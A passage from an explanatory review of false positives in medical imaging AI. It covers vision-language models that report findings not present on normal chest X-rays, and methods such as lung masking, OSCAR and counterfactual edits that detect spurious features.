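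*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review covering many kinds of medical software, found 13 studies that measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse. These totals can hide whether explanations help clinicians catch false positives, because an explanation that makes people follow the AI more often will look helpful in a study where the AI is usually right. In two studies in the review, explanations of wrong advice did lower clinicians' trust in the AI.

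The quality of the evidence is also a problem. The systematic review that covers the neurosurgeons rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, at low risk of bias. One of the eight tested 118 people who were not medical experts. It found that counterfactual images gave them a better understanding of a model than heatmaps did, and also more trust in it, which is a benefit only when the model is right.

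Some researchers now tell radiologists when a model is likely to be unreliable, instead of asking them to judge its reasons. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a mammography study from the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. The software sorted its predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and advised radiologists to rely on their own judgement in the uncertain cases. Sensitivity was 95% with this advice, 73.3% with standard software and 61.7% without software. Specificity and positive predictive value did not differ significantly.

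The study's results are hard to apply to healthy women because its test set must have contained a very large proportion of cancers. Without software, only 66.4% of the negative readings were correct. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so even a poor reader's negative readings are correct more than 99% of the time.

Training may help readers more directly. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues cite research by Bernstein and colleagues, which found that radiologists are less influenced by wrong results if they are suitably trained and expect the software to make mistakes. Similarly, people in the dog-breed study firmly rejected the unreliable model only after a warning.

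## Vision-language models that report disease on normal chest X-rays

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Given a healthy chest X-ray, it may report a little fluid beside the left lung and suggest a follow-up scan. Researchers call such errors hallucinations. A fabricated finding is an abnormality that the model reports but the image does not show. On a normal X-ray, it is a false positive with a written explanation, often in the style of a radiologist's report.

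In most of these models, one network converts the X-ray into numbers and a language model then writes the answer by repeatedly picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Radiology reports often mention fluid around the lungs, so the language model can write a fluent sentence about it with little support from the image.

### Six models and 153 normal films

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 frontal chest X-rays, 153 of them normal, from 220 patients at one US hospital. Each model received three separate requests per film: describe all the findings, say whether a particular finding is present, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that could explain the image). Software then searched the 15,408 answers for 12 findings, allowing for negations such as "no evidence of", and compared the results with the films' labels.

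A normal chest X-ray has no findings to miss, so the only errors this software can detect on one are fabricated findings. The table shows the share of answers with at least one error, averaged over the three requests.

| Model | Normal films | Films with one finding |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 7.6% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 78.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.3% | 66.5% |
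| InternVL2 | 70.8% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 66.5% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash are commercial models from late 2025. The other four are older models that anyone can download.

BiomedCLIP's low error rate on normal films overstates its accuracy. The model measures how well an image matches each finding on a fixed list and reports those above a set similarity, rather than writing its own text. On films with one finding, 81.1% of its answers contained an error, and more than half of all its errors were omissions.

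Software labeled a film normal if it found no abnormality in the radiologist's report, and nobody re-read the films to check. If the radiologist left out a minor finding or the software misread the report, a model's correct description of the finding would count as a false positive. Such mistakes probably inflate all six rates somewhat, but they can hardly explain the gap between 7.6% and 89.1%, because every model was tested on the same films.

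### How the question changes the error rate

The request for a differential diagnosis produced the most errors. Over all 856 films, normal and abnormal, the error rates were:

| Model | Describe | Yes or no | Differential diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 79.1% | 27.6% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% |
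| InternVL2 | 97.2% | 33.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% |

Asking for a differential diagnosis implies that the patient has a disease. Wang and Li acknowledge that this may encourage models to speculate about normal films, and an answer that lists pneumonia only as a possibility may count as an error.

Wang and Li recommend yes-or-no questions as the easiest first defence, since they lowered the error rate by 55 percentage points on average. But the correct answer was "yes" for 79% of these questions, so a model that always answers "yes" would be wrong only 21% of the time. LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini 3 Flash had almost exactly that error rate, and Wang and Li note that both default to "yes".

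On a normal film, the correct answer is always "no". The 153 normal films therefore account for most of the roughly 180 questions with that answer, and specificity on these questions mainly reflects how a model treats normal films. Wang and Li report specificity for only one model. For most of the others, it follows from the error rate and the balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity:

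error rate = 0.79 × (1 − sensitivity) + 0.21 × (1 − specificity)

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (as reported) | 21% | 89% |
| GPT-5.1 | about 67% | about 81% |
| BiomedCLIP | about 71% | about 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 98% | about 7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | about 100% | about 0% |

GPT-5.1 made fewer false reports on normal films when asked a yes-or-no question. It gave a false "yes" about 19% of the time, and its 54.0% average on normal films implies that it fabricated something in about 72% of its answers to the other two requests. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same calculation gives about 93% for yes-or-no questions and 87% for the other two, so switching to yes-or-no questions would not have helped healthy patients.

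### Whether normal films attract the worst errors

Wang and Li conclude that errors are most severe on normal films. They had another language model, from Google's Gemini family, rate each error from 1 (no clinical effect) to 3 (wrong treatment or a missed disease). On normal films, 51.9% of the errors were rated 3, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% on the three groups of abnormal films.

The result looks different if one counts answers instead of errors. The table gives the share of answers with at least one severe error.

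| Model | Normal | One finding | Two or three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 32.8% | 42.1% | 37.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.7% | 50.6% | 31.0% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.9% | 55.2% | 49.7% | 39.5% |
| InternVL2 | 73.2% | 81.3% | 65.9% | 67.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 75.8% | 71.9% | 73.6% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.2% | 86.6% | 87.4% | 83.0% |

Of the six models, only Gemini 3 Flash made severe errors more often on normal films than on any other type. The average severe error rate across the six models was 58% on normal films and 65% on films with one finding.

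Both counts can be right, because one is the share of errors that are severe and the other is the share of answers that contain a severe error. Suppose an answer about a normal film contains two fabricated findings, one of them severe, while an answer about a film showing disease contains one severe error and three minor ones, such as a wrong side or an overstated size. Half of the errors in the first answer are severe and a quarter in the second, but each answer contains one severe error. The share of answers with a severe error matters more to a patient.

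The ratings themselves are also doubtful. Wang and Li compared the rating model with human reviewers on 210 answers. The reviewers found no error in 38 of these, and the rating model reported errors in 34 of the 38. The model that looked for false positives thus had a specificity of about 11%. This may be why it found severe errors in 32.8% of BiomedCLIP's answers on normal films, when the keyword software had found errors of any kind in only 7.6%. (GPT-5.1's severity figures come from the keyword software, because GPT-5.1 served as a second rater for the other models.)

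### What models report when there is no image

Wang and Li suspect that models report disease on normal films because their training data contains too many abnormal reports. The errors they counted fit this explanation. The models most often falsely reported common findings, such as hazy patches in the lung, fluid around it and an enlarged heart, and tended to miss rarer ones, including 71.2% of the collapsed lungs and 75.0% of the fractures.

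Asking a model about an image without supplying one can reveal what the model has learned to expect. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models of the GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 generation this way, using 200 questions from 20 fields. One example is whether a chest X-ray shows anything abnormal. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When also instructed to rely on the visual evidence, most models confidently described the missing image 90% to 100% of the time.

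Asadi and colleagues then asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe a chest X-ray and give a final diagnosis. The prompt said that one image was attached, but there was none. Some answers were "normal" and some pointed out the missing image, but the larger share named a disease. The same happened when the prompt asked about brain scans, heart tracings, tissue slides and photographs of moles.

Without an image, a model's answer can depend only on the wording of the request and what the model learned in training. If that answer leans towards disease, a normal X-ray has to provide enough evidence against disease to outweigh that tendency. As with the chest drains, the evidence from the X-ray multiplies the model's starting odds.

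Suppose a normal-looking film gives a model only weak evidence against disease, because such films are half as common among sick patients as among healthy ones (a likelihood ratio of 0.5). If the model starts from a 60% chance of disease, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75, which is still a 43% chance. If it starts from 5%, which is more realistic for many clinics, the chance falls below 3%. These numbers are invented, and no one has measured a real model's starting point this way.

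The wording of the request may explain part of the lean towards disease, since people who ask for a diagnosis usually have a reason. When asked whether a missing chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, GPT-5 wrote a complete report of a normal chest. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) also found a different default with yes-or-no questions. When chest X-rays were replaced with random noise or a photograph of a cat, three newer open models, Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5, said "no" every time they answered. Gemma 4 often declined to answer because the picture showed no chest.

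A model that describes a missing image may still use the images it does receive. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that Gemini 3 Pro's descriptions generally matched the exam images. GPT-5.1 did not score significantly better with the images than without them.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested more directly whether models use the X-ray. They kept the question the same but swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite. Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 changed only about half of their originally correct answers. Some of the unchanged answers may be misreadings of the new X-ray, so the models did not necessarily ignore it half the time.

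Asadi and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because it rewards a model for producing the right words, which the model can often guess from the question alone. They trained a small language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays without the images. On new questions of the same kind, it beat all the large vision-language models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will interpret a healthy patient's X-ray.

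### The same model at different hospitals

*Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested three older open models specialised in medicine. The X-rays came from intensive-care patients and outpatients in the US, and from patients at a regional hospital in Spain. The researchers asked the models about six findings, either by requesting a single written account or by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each finding.

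In the written accounts, the model CheXagent had a higher false-positive rate on the intensive-care films than on the outpatient films. The difference was 56 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40 to 71) for atelectasis, in which part of the lung has lost its air, 26 points for fluid in the lungs, and about 18 points for fluid around them.

Intensive-care patients without atelectasis often have other lung problems, which may explain part of the difference in false-positive rates. The labels also differed. Few intensive-care reports clearly ruled out atelectasis, so the false-positive rate there is based on few films, only 18 for a second model, MedGemma 4B. Yu and colleagues could not separate the effects of patients, X-ray machines and labels. The difference also depends on the model. On films from the same hospitals, MedGemma had a higher false-positive rate in intensive care for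 only two findings.

At the Spanish hospital, MedGemma reported no findings in 21,862 judgements, giving it a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. Its answers still matched the labels more than 90% of the time because each finding appeared on fewer than 10% of the films. Accuracy alone, or the false positive rate alone, would not have shown the hospital that the model missed every finding.

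This lack of reported findings occurred only in the written accounts. The third model, LLaVA-Med, was affected even more by the format. It reported no findings in 60,070 judgements from written accounts, but answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question. The software that reads the answers may be partly responsible, because it could count all six findings as absent when an account called the whole film normal. Lotfinia and colleagues also found that software had read LLaVA-Med's sentence "The chest No. is a reference number" as a "no".

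Smaller changes in wording also affect results. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on medical devices in 4,813 chest X-rays. Rewording the prompt could double or triple sensitivity. A hospital would therefore have to measure false positives with its own patients and prompt, and measure them again if either changed.

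Yu and colleagues also had one doctoral researcher in medical imaging check 150 films against the labels. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team deliberately included films with suspected label errors, so the labels are probably more accurate overall than in this sample. Still, some of the models' apparent false positives are likely labeling errors.

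### Models released in 2026

Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, compared GPT-5.4, an early 2026 model, with the older Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models yes-or-no questions about an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs. For each finding, they used 750 X-rays with it and 750 without it. Each range below spans the results for the three findings.

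| Model | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836–0.883 | 4%–42% | 98%–99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.698–0.761 | 40%–88% | 46%–86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.745–0.770 | 67%–97% | 24%–80% |

GPT-5.4 almost never gave a false alarm, but it detected only about 32 of the 750 films with fluid in the lungs. The confidence it stated with each answer still ranked the films fairly well, as measured by AUC. A hospital could in principle treat that confidence as a score and set a lower threshold, which would detect more cases but reduce specificity. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, reported fluid in the lungs on 76% of the films without it.

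GPT-5.4 may be more cautious than GPT-5.1, which had a specificity of about 81% on Wang and Li's yes-or-no questions. However, the two studies used different films and prompts, and some films without the finding in question in the newer study showed other diseases.

The newer open models still raise many false alarms. Lotfinia and colleagues asked the models and two radiologists 200 yes-or-no questions, half of them about a finding that was absent. Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 wrongly answered "yes" to 40–49% of that half. The radiologists' scores imply false-positive rates of 14% and 26%. These rates are high for specialists, which suggests that some labels were wrong or the images were hard to judge.

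Later tests are less informative about normal X-rays because they give a single score per task, which does not separate false alarms from missed disease. The rates of these two errors can differ widely, as they do for GPT-5.4. *MedBench v5* (2026) reports that the best models of mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached only around 50 points on clinical tasks with images. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), a GPT-6 model called Luna scored 0.73 for chest X-ray findings and 0.95 for pneumonia in children.

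### Voting, length warnings and checks on the image

Wang and Li also tried to remove fabricated findings by combining the six models and keeping a finding only if enough models reported it. In the table, fabrication is the share of absent findings that the combined system reports, and omission is the share of real findings that it misses.

| Votes required | Fabrication | Omission | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
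| 1 of 6 | 0.329 | 0.124 | 29% |
| 2 of 6 | 0.149 | 0.300 | 42% |
| 3 of 6 | 0.054 | 0.530 | 58% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.008 | 0.727 | 85% |

Requiring more votes works like raising a threshold. With three votes, fabrication falls from 0.329 to 0.054, but the system misses more than half of the real findings.

If errors were independent and equally common on normal films, a fabrication rate of 0.054 per finding would leave only about 51% of normal films (0.946¹²) with none of the 12 findings fabricated. The PPV of 58% comes from a sample in which each finding was present on 13% of films on average. For a finding present on 1% of films, the PPV would drop to about 8%.

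Wang and Li got their best overall balance of correct and missed findings (fabrication 0.099, omission 0.358) by giving more weight to models whose stated confidence matched their accuracy. This gave Gemini 3 Flash 39.5% of the vote, although it had the most false positives on normal films. By the published figures, LLaVA-NeXT gets about 16%. Both models answer "yes" to nearly everything, and together they could outvote the other four because a finding needs half of the total weight. A system meant to protect healthy patients would need weights based on specificity.

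A simpler warning flags answers by length. Answers with errors averaged 1,297 characters, and answers without errors averaged 402. A cutoff of 745 characters caught 68.7% of the answers with errors and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the rest. But the cutoff mostly separates open requests from yes-or-no questions. The five models that write their own text averaged more than 1,200 characters on both open requests (descriptions and differential diagnoses) and under 400 on yes-or-no questions, so the warning would flag most long answers, whether or not they contained errors. Within a single kind of question, length predicted errors with an AUC of 0.789 for differential diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449, no better than chance, for yes-or-no answers.

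The models' stated confidence is not a reliable guide to whether their answers are correct. Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was 100% for 89% of its answers, and about three quarters of those answers contained errors.

Asadi and colleagues propose comparing each answer with the one the model gives when it has no image. If the two are nearly the same, the answer probably does not depend on the image. They report that a system for heart images that includes such comparisons completely stopped describing images it had not been given, without losing accuracy. But a chest X-ray model that always gives a normal report when it has no image would fail this check on every healthy patient whose X-ray it read correctly, because the two reports would match.

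Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, check each statement in an answer separately. Their method, CLEAR, works as follows:

1. It splits the answer into short statements, such as "small effusion on the left".
2. A second model finds the part of the image that each statement is about.
3. CLEAR alters that part and asks the original model the same question again.
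4. It measures whether the statement survives in the new answer and how much worse it now fits the image.
5. From these measurements, it estimates the risk that the image never supported the statement.

If the model still reports fluid after CLEAR has altered the area where the fluid should be, the model probably did not base that statement on that area. On X-rays from the US hospital in Wang and Li's study, CLEAR's warnings had an average precision of 90.2%, compared with 85.1% for an earlier method. CLEAR requires no access to the model's inner workings, so it could be used to check a commercial product.

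Statements about healthy lungs are harder to check. "No fluid around the lungs" may stay the same after CLEAR alters one area, because it depends on the whole X-ray. A fabricated statement can also stay the same, so Zou and colleagues do not treat an unchanged statement as proof of an error and have CLEAR combine several measurements.

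## Tests that find a spurious feature

Several tests for spurious features work on the same principle as CLEAR. Researchers change the images or the mix of patients and compare the scores, so nobody has to judge whether a heatmap makes sense.

### Hiding the lungs

If a model still recognises a lung disease after somebody has blacked out the lungs, it may be using something other than the disease. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection from a Spanish hospital. Another network had already outlined the lungs on each film. The researchers made five versions of every film:

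- the full film
- the film with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the film with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs, inside their outline
- only the rectangle around the lungs

They trained separate networks on each version to recognise five conditions, and then tested the networks on all five versions.

For fluid around the lungs, every network had an AUC of at least 0.85 on the version it had trained on, even when the black rectangle covered the lungs and much of the film. For pneumonia, the networks given only the area outside the rectangle reached 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUC of 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the masked films must have contained more information than those three facts.

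Networks trained on full films matter most, because products are trained that way. The study's preprint, *Mask of truth* (2024), gives their results for fluid around the lungs:

| What the network saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything except the lungs | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs, inside their outline | 0.47 |
| Only the rectangle around the lungs | 0.91 |

For all five conditions, these networks did better without the lungs than with the lungs alone.

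The 0.47 result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks, and weaker than the 0.86. Fluid collects between the lung and the chest wall, so some of it may lie outside the lung outline. The network also hadn't been trained on images of lungs against a black background, and unfamiliar images can cause errors whatever a network has learned. Networks trained on such images reached at least 0.85, so the lungs alone contain usable evidence.

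### What a mask leaves behind

Blacking out the lungs leaves their outline, which can show real signs of disease. For example, fluid blunts the lower corners of the lungs, and an enlarged heart pushes into the left lung. In brain scans, a model can separate diseased from healthy nearly as well using shapes alone. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) reduced scans to pure black and white, which removes the grey tones of the tissue. At the best of three brightness cut-offs, the AUC for Alzheimer's disease was 0.69, against 0.72 for ordinary scans. Average specificity fell further, from 84% to 75%, though it varied a lot between training runs.

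The rectangles in the chest study remove the silhouette, but their size and position still depend on the lungs. They also leave real evidence of some conditions visible. An enlarged heart, for instance, may show between the lungs when only the lungs are blacked out.

Sourget and colleagues therefore enlarged the masks step by step. If the networks relied on tissue just outside the lungs, their performance should have dropped sharply early on. For most conditions, the steepest drop came only when the mask covered most of the film, and for pneumonia the AUC stayed above chance until the mask covered all of it. The reverse test started with only the lungs visible and gradually revealed their surroundings. Results came close to those on full films only after a wide margin around the lungs was visible. The networks apparently used some evidence near the lungs and some near the edge of the film.

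A radiology resident with five years of experience also read 75 films, three for each combination of condition and version. The resident found 2 of the 35 instances of the conditions in the films with hidden lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. The networks were therefore mostly using something on these films that the resident could not recognise as a sign of disease.

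This supports the shortcut explanation but does not prove it. There was only one reader, who found even some full films hard to judge without knowing the direction of the beam. A network might also detect a real sign that people overlook.

Masking does not require researchers to guess the shortcut in advance. They only need an outline of the area where the disease appears. But the test does not identify the shortcut, and Sourget and colleagues say that it measures only the risk of shortcut learning.

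Comparing networks that see only the relevant area of an image with networks that see everything else can miss a shortcut inside that area. One experiment used 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye to detect glaucoma, which doctors recognise from the optic disc. Networks trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, while those that saw only the disc reached 0.78. This suggests that the networks use the right evidence, but the result could look the same if they relied on a shortcut inside the disc.

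The relevant feature in glaucoma is how much of the optic disc its central hollow, the cup, takes up, not the size of the disc. When the researchers slightly widened the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images alone, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. The networks seem to have used size as evidence of glaucoma, so a healthy person with a large disc could get a false positive. The wider opening also revealed a rim of tissue absent from these networks' training images, which may have contributed to the increase.

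### OSCAR

OSCAR tests whether a model uses a particular attribute of the patient, such as sex, and tries to locate the evidence in the image. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues designed it for cues that people cannot see (*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, 2025). It compares heatmaps by calculation, so no person has to interpret them.

The method needs three networks. The first is the disease model under test. The second predicts the attribute, here the patient's sex, from the same kind of image. The third is a reference model for the disease, trained on data in which the disease is about equally common in both sexes. The comparison then works as follows:

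1. Each network produces a heatmap for every image in a test set.
2. The program divides each heatmap into regions, such as the squares of a grid, and averages the heatmap's values within each region.
3. It ranks the regions of each image, with 1 for the most important.
4. It takes each region's median rank over all images, which gives one list of ranks per network.
5. It calculates how similar the lists of the tested model and the sex model are, after removing what both have in common with the reference model.

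The last step matters because a disease model and a sex model might both concentrate on the middle of the chest for ordinary reasons. The program fits a straight line that predicts the tested model's ranks from the reference model's ranks, and keeps the errors of that prediction, e. It does the same for the sex model, which gives a second set of errors, f. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets:

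ρ = Σ eᵣfᵣ / √(Σ eᵣ² × Σ fᵣ²)

where r runs over the regions. An equivalent formula uses the three ordinary correlations between the lists, with T for the tested model, S for the sex model and B for the reference model:

ρ = (r(T,S) − r(T,B) × r(S,B)) / √((1 − r(T,B)²) × (1 − r(S,B)²))

In two invented cases, the correlation r(T,S) between the tested model T and the sex model S is 0.6. In the first, the reference model B, a normal disease model, resembles neither much, with r(T,B) = 0.3 and r(S,B) = 0.2. The partial correlation is then 0.58, so the suspicion remains. In the second, r(T,B) = 0.9 and r(S,B) = 0.65, so the partial correlation is only 0.05. Here the tested model resembles the sex model only because both resemble the normal disease model.

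The program locates the shortcut by standardising the errors and multiplying eᵣ by fᵣ for each region. The regions with the largest positive products contribute most to the correlation.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, Stanford chest X-rays and brain scans. For the X-rays, they deliberately built a training set in which sex almost gave away the diagnosis:

| | Women | Men |
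|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 4,975 | 25 |
| No fluid | 25 | 4,975 |

A network that learns this shortcut will report fluid in healthy women and miss it in men who have it. On test films with equal numbers of each group, one network was right only about 26% of the time in its worst group. The partial correlation for that type of network was between 0.90 and 0.92, depending on how the program divided the image. It was between 0.76 and 0.80 for a second type, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease and sex on the brain scans.

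To check whether the high correlation came from the bias in the dataset, the researchers added more scans of healthy women and of men with fluid until these made up 40% of the training set. The partial correlation on the X-rays fell towards zero.

A simpler test did not show this change. Many researchers check whether a program can predict the patient's sex from a disease model's internal numbers. For the first type of network, the program's AUC was 0.924 on the most biased model and 0.909 on the balanced one. Both models contained information about sex, but their results for the worst-performing group differed greatly, so finding this information in a network does not prove that the network relies on it.

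OSCAR was less successful at locating the shortcut on chest X-rays, where the important regions were spread over much of the film. The researchers suggest the shadow of breast tissue as one possible reason, but they can't confirm it.

OSCAR requires a named attribute, images labeled for that attribute, and enough data to train a balanced reference model. The images must line up so that a given square covers roughly the same anatomy in every patient. OSCAR can miss a shortcut that affects only a small group of patients, because it takes medians over the whole test set. Any faults in the heatmaps also affect its results. Two networks can rank the same regions highly while using different features within them. The chest X-ray experiment used a far stronger link than most real datasets contain, and weaker links gave weaker correlations.

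### Adding or removing a suspected feature

The most direct test is to change only the suspected feature. Researchers have done this with ink and coloured stickers beside moles and with text markers on X-rays. A pacemaker or chest drain is harder to add to or remove from an image because it overlaps the anatomy.

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise, to edit pacemakers out of chest X-rays. The program adds noise to an X-ray and removes it in steps, while a second network that recognises pacemakers steers the result towards "no pacemaker". Halfway through, the program starts restricting changes to areas that already differ from the original, which protects the rest of the chest. The researchers then compare the disease model's scores before and after the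 edit.

The test was checked on disease models trained on data with links of known strength. The table shows the average change in the disease score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature and disease | Diseased training images with the feature | Change after removal | Change after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75% | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 |
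| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 100% | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| | 75% | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Ruler, malignant mole | 100% | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| | 75% | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| | 50% | +0.04 | +0.03 |

The changes grow with the strength of the link, as expected. However, erasing chest drains barely lowered the scores even in the most biased model, while adding drains raised them by 0.22. A developer who only erased drains would have concluded that the model hardly used them. Adding drains to normal scans is also the more relevant test for false positives, because it imitates a healthy patient who has a drain.

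The average change can also hide changes in individual scores. In the balanced pacemaker data, individual scores moved by 0.12 on average, but some rose and others fell, so the average change was close to zero. The edit itself evidently changes the model's scores a little, so a test needs a comparison to show how much movement is normal.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, builds such a comparison into the test. Gurram erased the disease instead of a spurious feature, and then made a second edit with the same tool and the same shape elsewhere in the original image. The second edit leaves the disease in place, so a model that merely reacts to traces of editing should respond to both. The measure is

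gap = P("absent" or "refer", given an erased finding) − P("absent" or "refer", given a control edit)

where "refer" means that the model passes the case to a doctor. A model that always answers "absent" never gives a false positive here, but its gap is zero.

Nine large models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, still reported 41% to 62% of the erased findings, with gaps between 0.27 and 0.47. That would be a very high false positive rate if the findings were really gone. However, two trainee physicians who did not know which images were edited still saw a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images, so some of the models' apparent errors may be correct. The result is most convincing for bowel images, where the physicians' readings gave better evidence that the erasures had worked and the models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

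Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, added one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays and found that scores for other diseases rose in all four public models tested. Even in Ark+, the least affected model overall, adding a lung mass raised the scores for other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. Such models treat signs of one disease as evidence of others, which leads to false positives.

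Two readers examined 800 edited films. For most diseases other than an enlarged heart, they saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the films meant to show that disease. A higher score for an enlarged heart may therefore be correct on many of these films. The readers found 93% of the films realistic, but they saw no real films for comparison.

Some features affect the whole image, so a tester cannot paste them in or cut them out. For example, the direction of the X-ray beam changes the apparent size of the heart. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that redraws a film as if the beam had come from the other side. One network detected the new direction in 99.6% of the edited films, but a second network, which checked for fluid around the lungs, matched the original label in only 73%. Some of the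 mismatch may come from the second network's own errors. But if the edit also changes the fluid, a change in a model's fluid score does not show that the model relies on beam direction.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* argues that an edit made to audit a classifier need not look clinically plausible, because the aim is to learn what the classifier responds to. That is reasonable when the audit is looking for anything the classifier responds to, but an edit that tests one named feature must also leave everything else in the image unchanged.

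All these edits can test only features that researchers already suspect, and they usually require images with and without the feature to train the editing program. The concept-based method was also unable to find unsuspected features in the experiments with planted hospital tags. But edits give the strongest evidence that a model uses a feature. Comparing patients with and without pacemakers gives weaker evidence because, as Weng and colleagues point out, films with pacemakers may also have text markers more often, and the comparison cannot show which of the two the model uses.

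### Images from another hospital

Testing a model on scans from another hospital can reveal that it relies on a spurious feature, even if no one suspects a particular feature beforehand. Both hospitals must use similar diagnostic standards, and the test won't detect shortcuts that work at both.

Sourget and colleagues expected networks trained with the lungs blacked out to do badly on 22,004 films from the US National Institutes of Health, since quirks of the training data should not carry over. Those networks had an AUC of 0.63 for fluid and 0.51 to 0.55 for the other four conditions. But networks trained only on the lungs did no better overall, with 0.53 for fluid and 0.54 to 0.60 for the rest, so a drop in performance on outside films does not prove that a network relied on a shortcut.

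Part of the drop occurred because all the outside films were full films, which the networks trained on masked films had not seen in training. This does not explain the drop for the networks trained on full films, which had an AUC for fluid of at least 0.85 in Spain and 0.72 in the US. Their drop may reflect shortcuts, different patients or different labels.

External tests can also reveal failures not caused by shortcuts. Gurram trained a small model, MedScope-4B, to answer according to what is visible. It reported only 9.6% of the erased findings, far fewer than the large models. But it missed all 48 collapsed lungs on films from a new source. Gurram traced this to the first stage of training, which included only four images of a collapsed lung, and to a later stage that made the model more cautious.

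### Specificity with and without the feature

In the last test, researchers sort the normal scans by whether they show the suspected feature and calculate specificity for each group. This test doesn't require edited images or scans from a second hospital.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays without a collapsed lung, and 100 of them show a chest drain.

| | With a drain | Without a drain | All |
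|---|---|---|---|
| Normal films | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| False positives | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Specificity | 70% | 95% | 92.5% |

The software's overall specificity is 92.5%, but splitting the results by whether patients have a drain shows that it raises a false alarm for three in ten patients who do. These patients are a tenth of the group but account for 40% of the false alarms.

The smaller group has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. With 100 films, the 95% confidence interval for the 70% figure runs from about 60% to 79%, which is clearly below 95%. If the hospital had only 10 normal films with a drain and the software flagged 3 of them, the interval would run from about 35% to 93%.

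The test also depends on accurate labels for the feature on normal scans, which are rare. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues published drain labels for Stanford films, and the NEATX project published them for 3,709 NIH films. Both sets cover only patients with a collapsed lung, so researchers cannot use them to measure false positives. When Sourget and colleagues tested CLIP-based models, they had to train a network on the NEATX labels to find drains on the normal films. That network produced the doubtful labels that Pedersen and colleagues later used for 22,931 normal films.

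Wrong labels usually make the difference look smaller. Suppose a network labels the 1,000 films above, finds 80 of the 100 drains, and reports a drain on 90 of the 900 films without one. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the software's, the group labelled "drain" contains 170 films:

false positives = 80 × 30% + 90 × 5% = 28.5, a specificity of 83%

The group labelled "no drain" contains the other 830:

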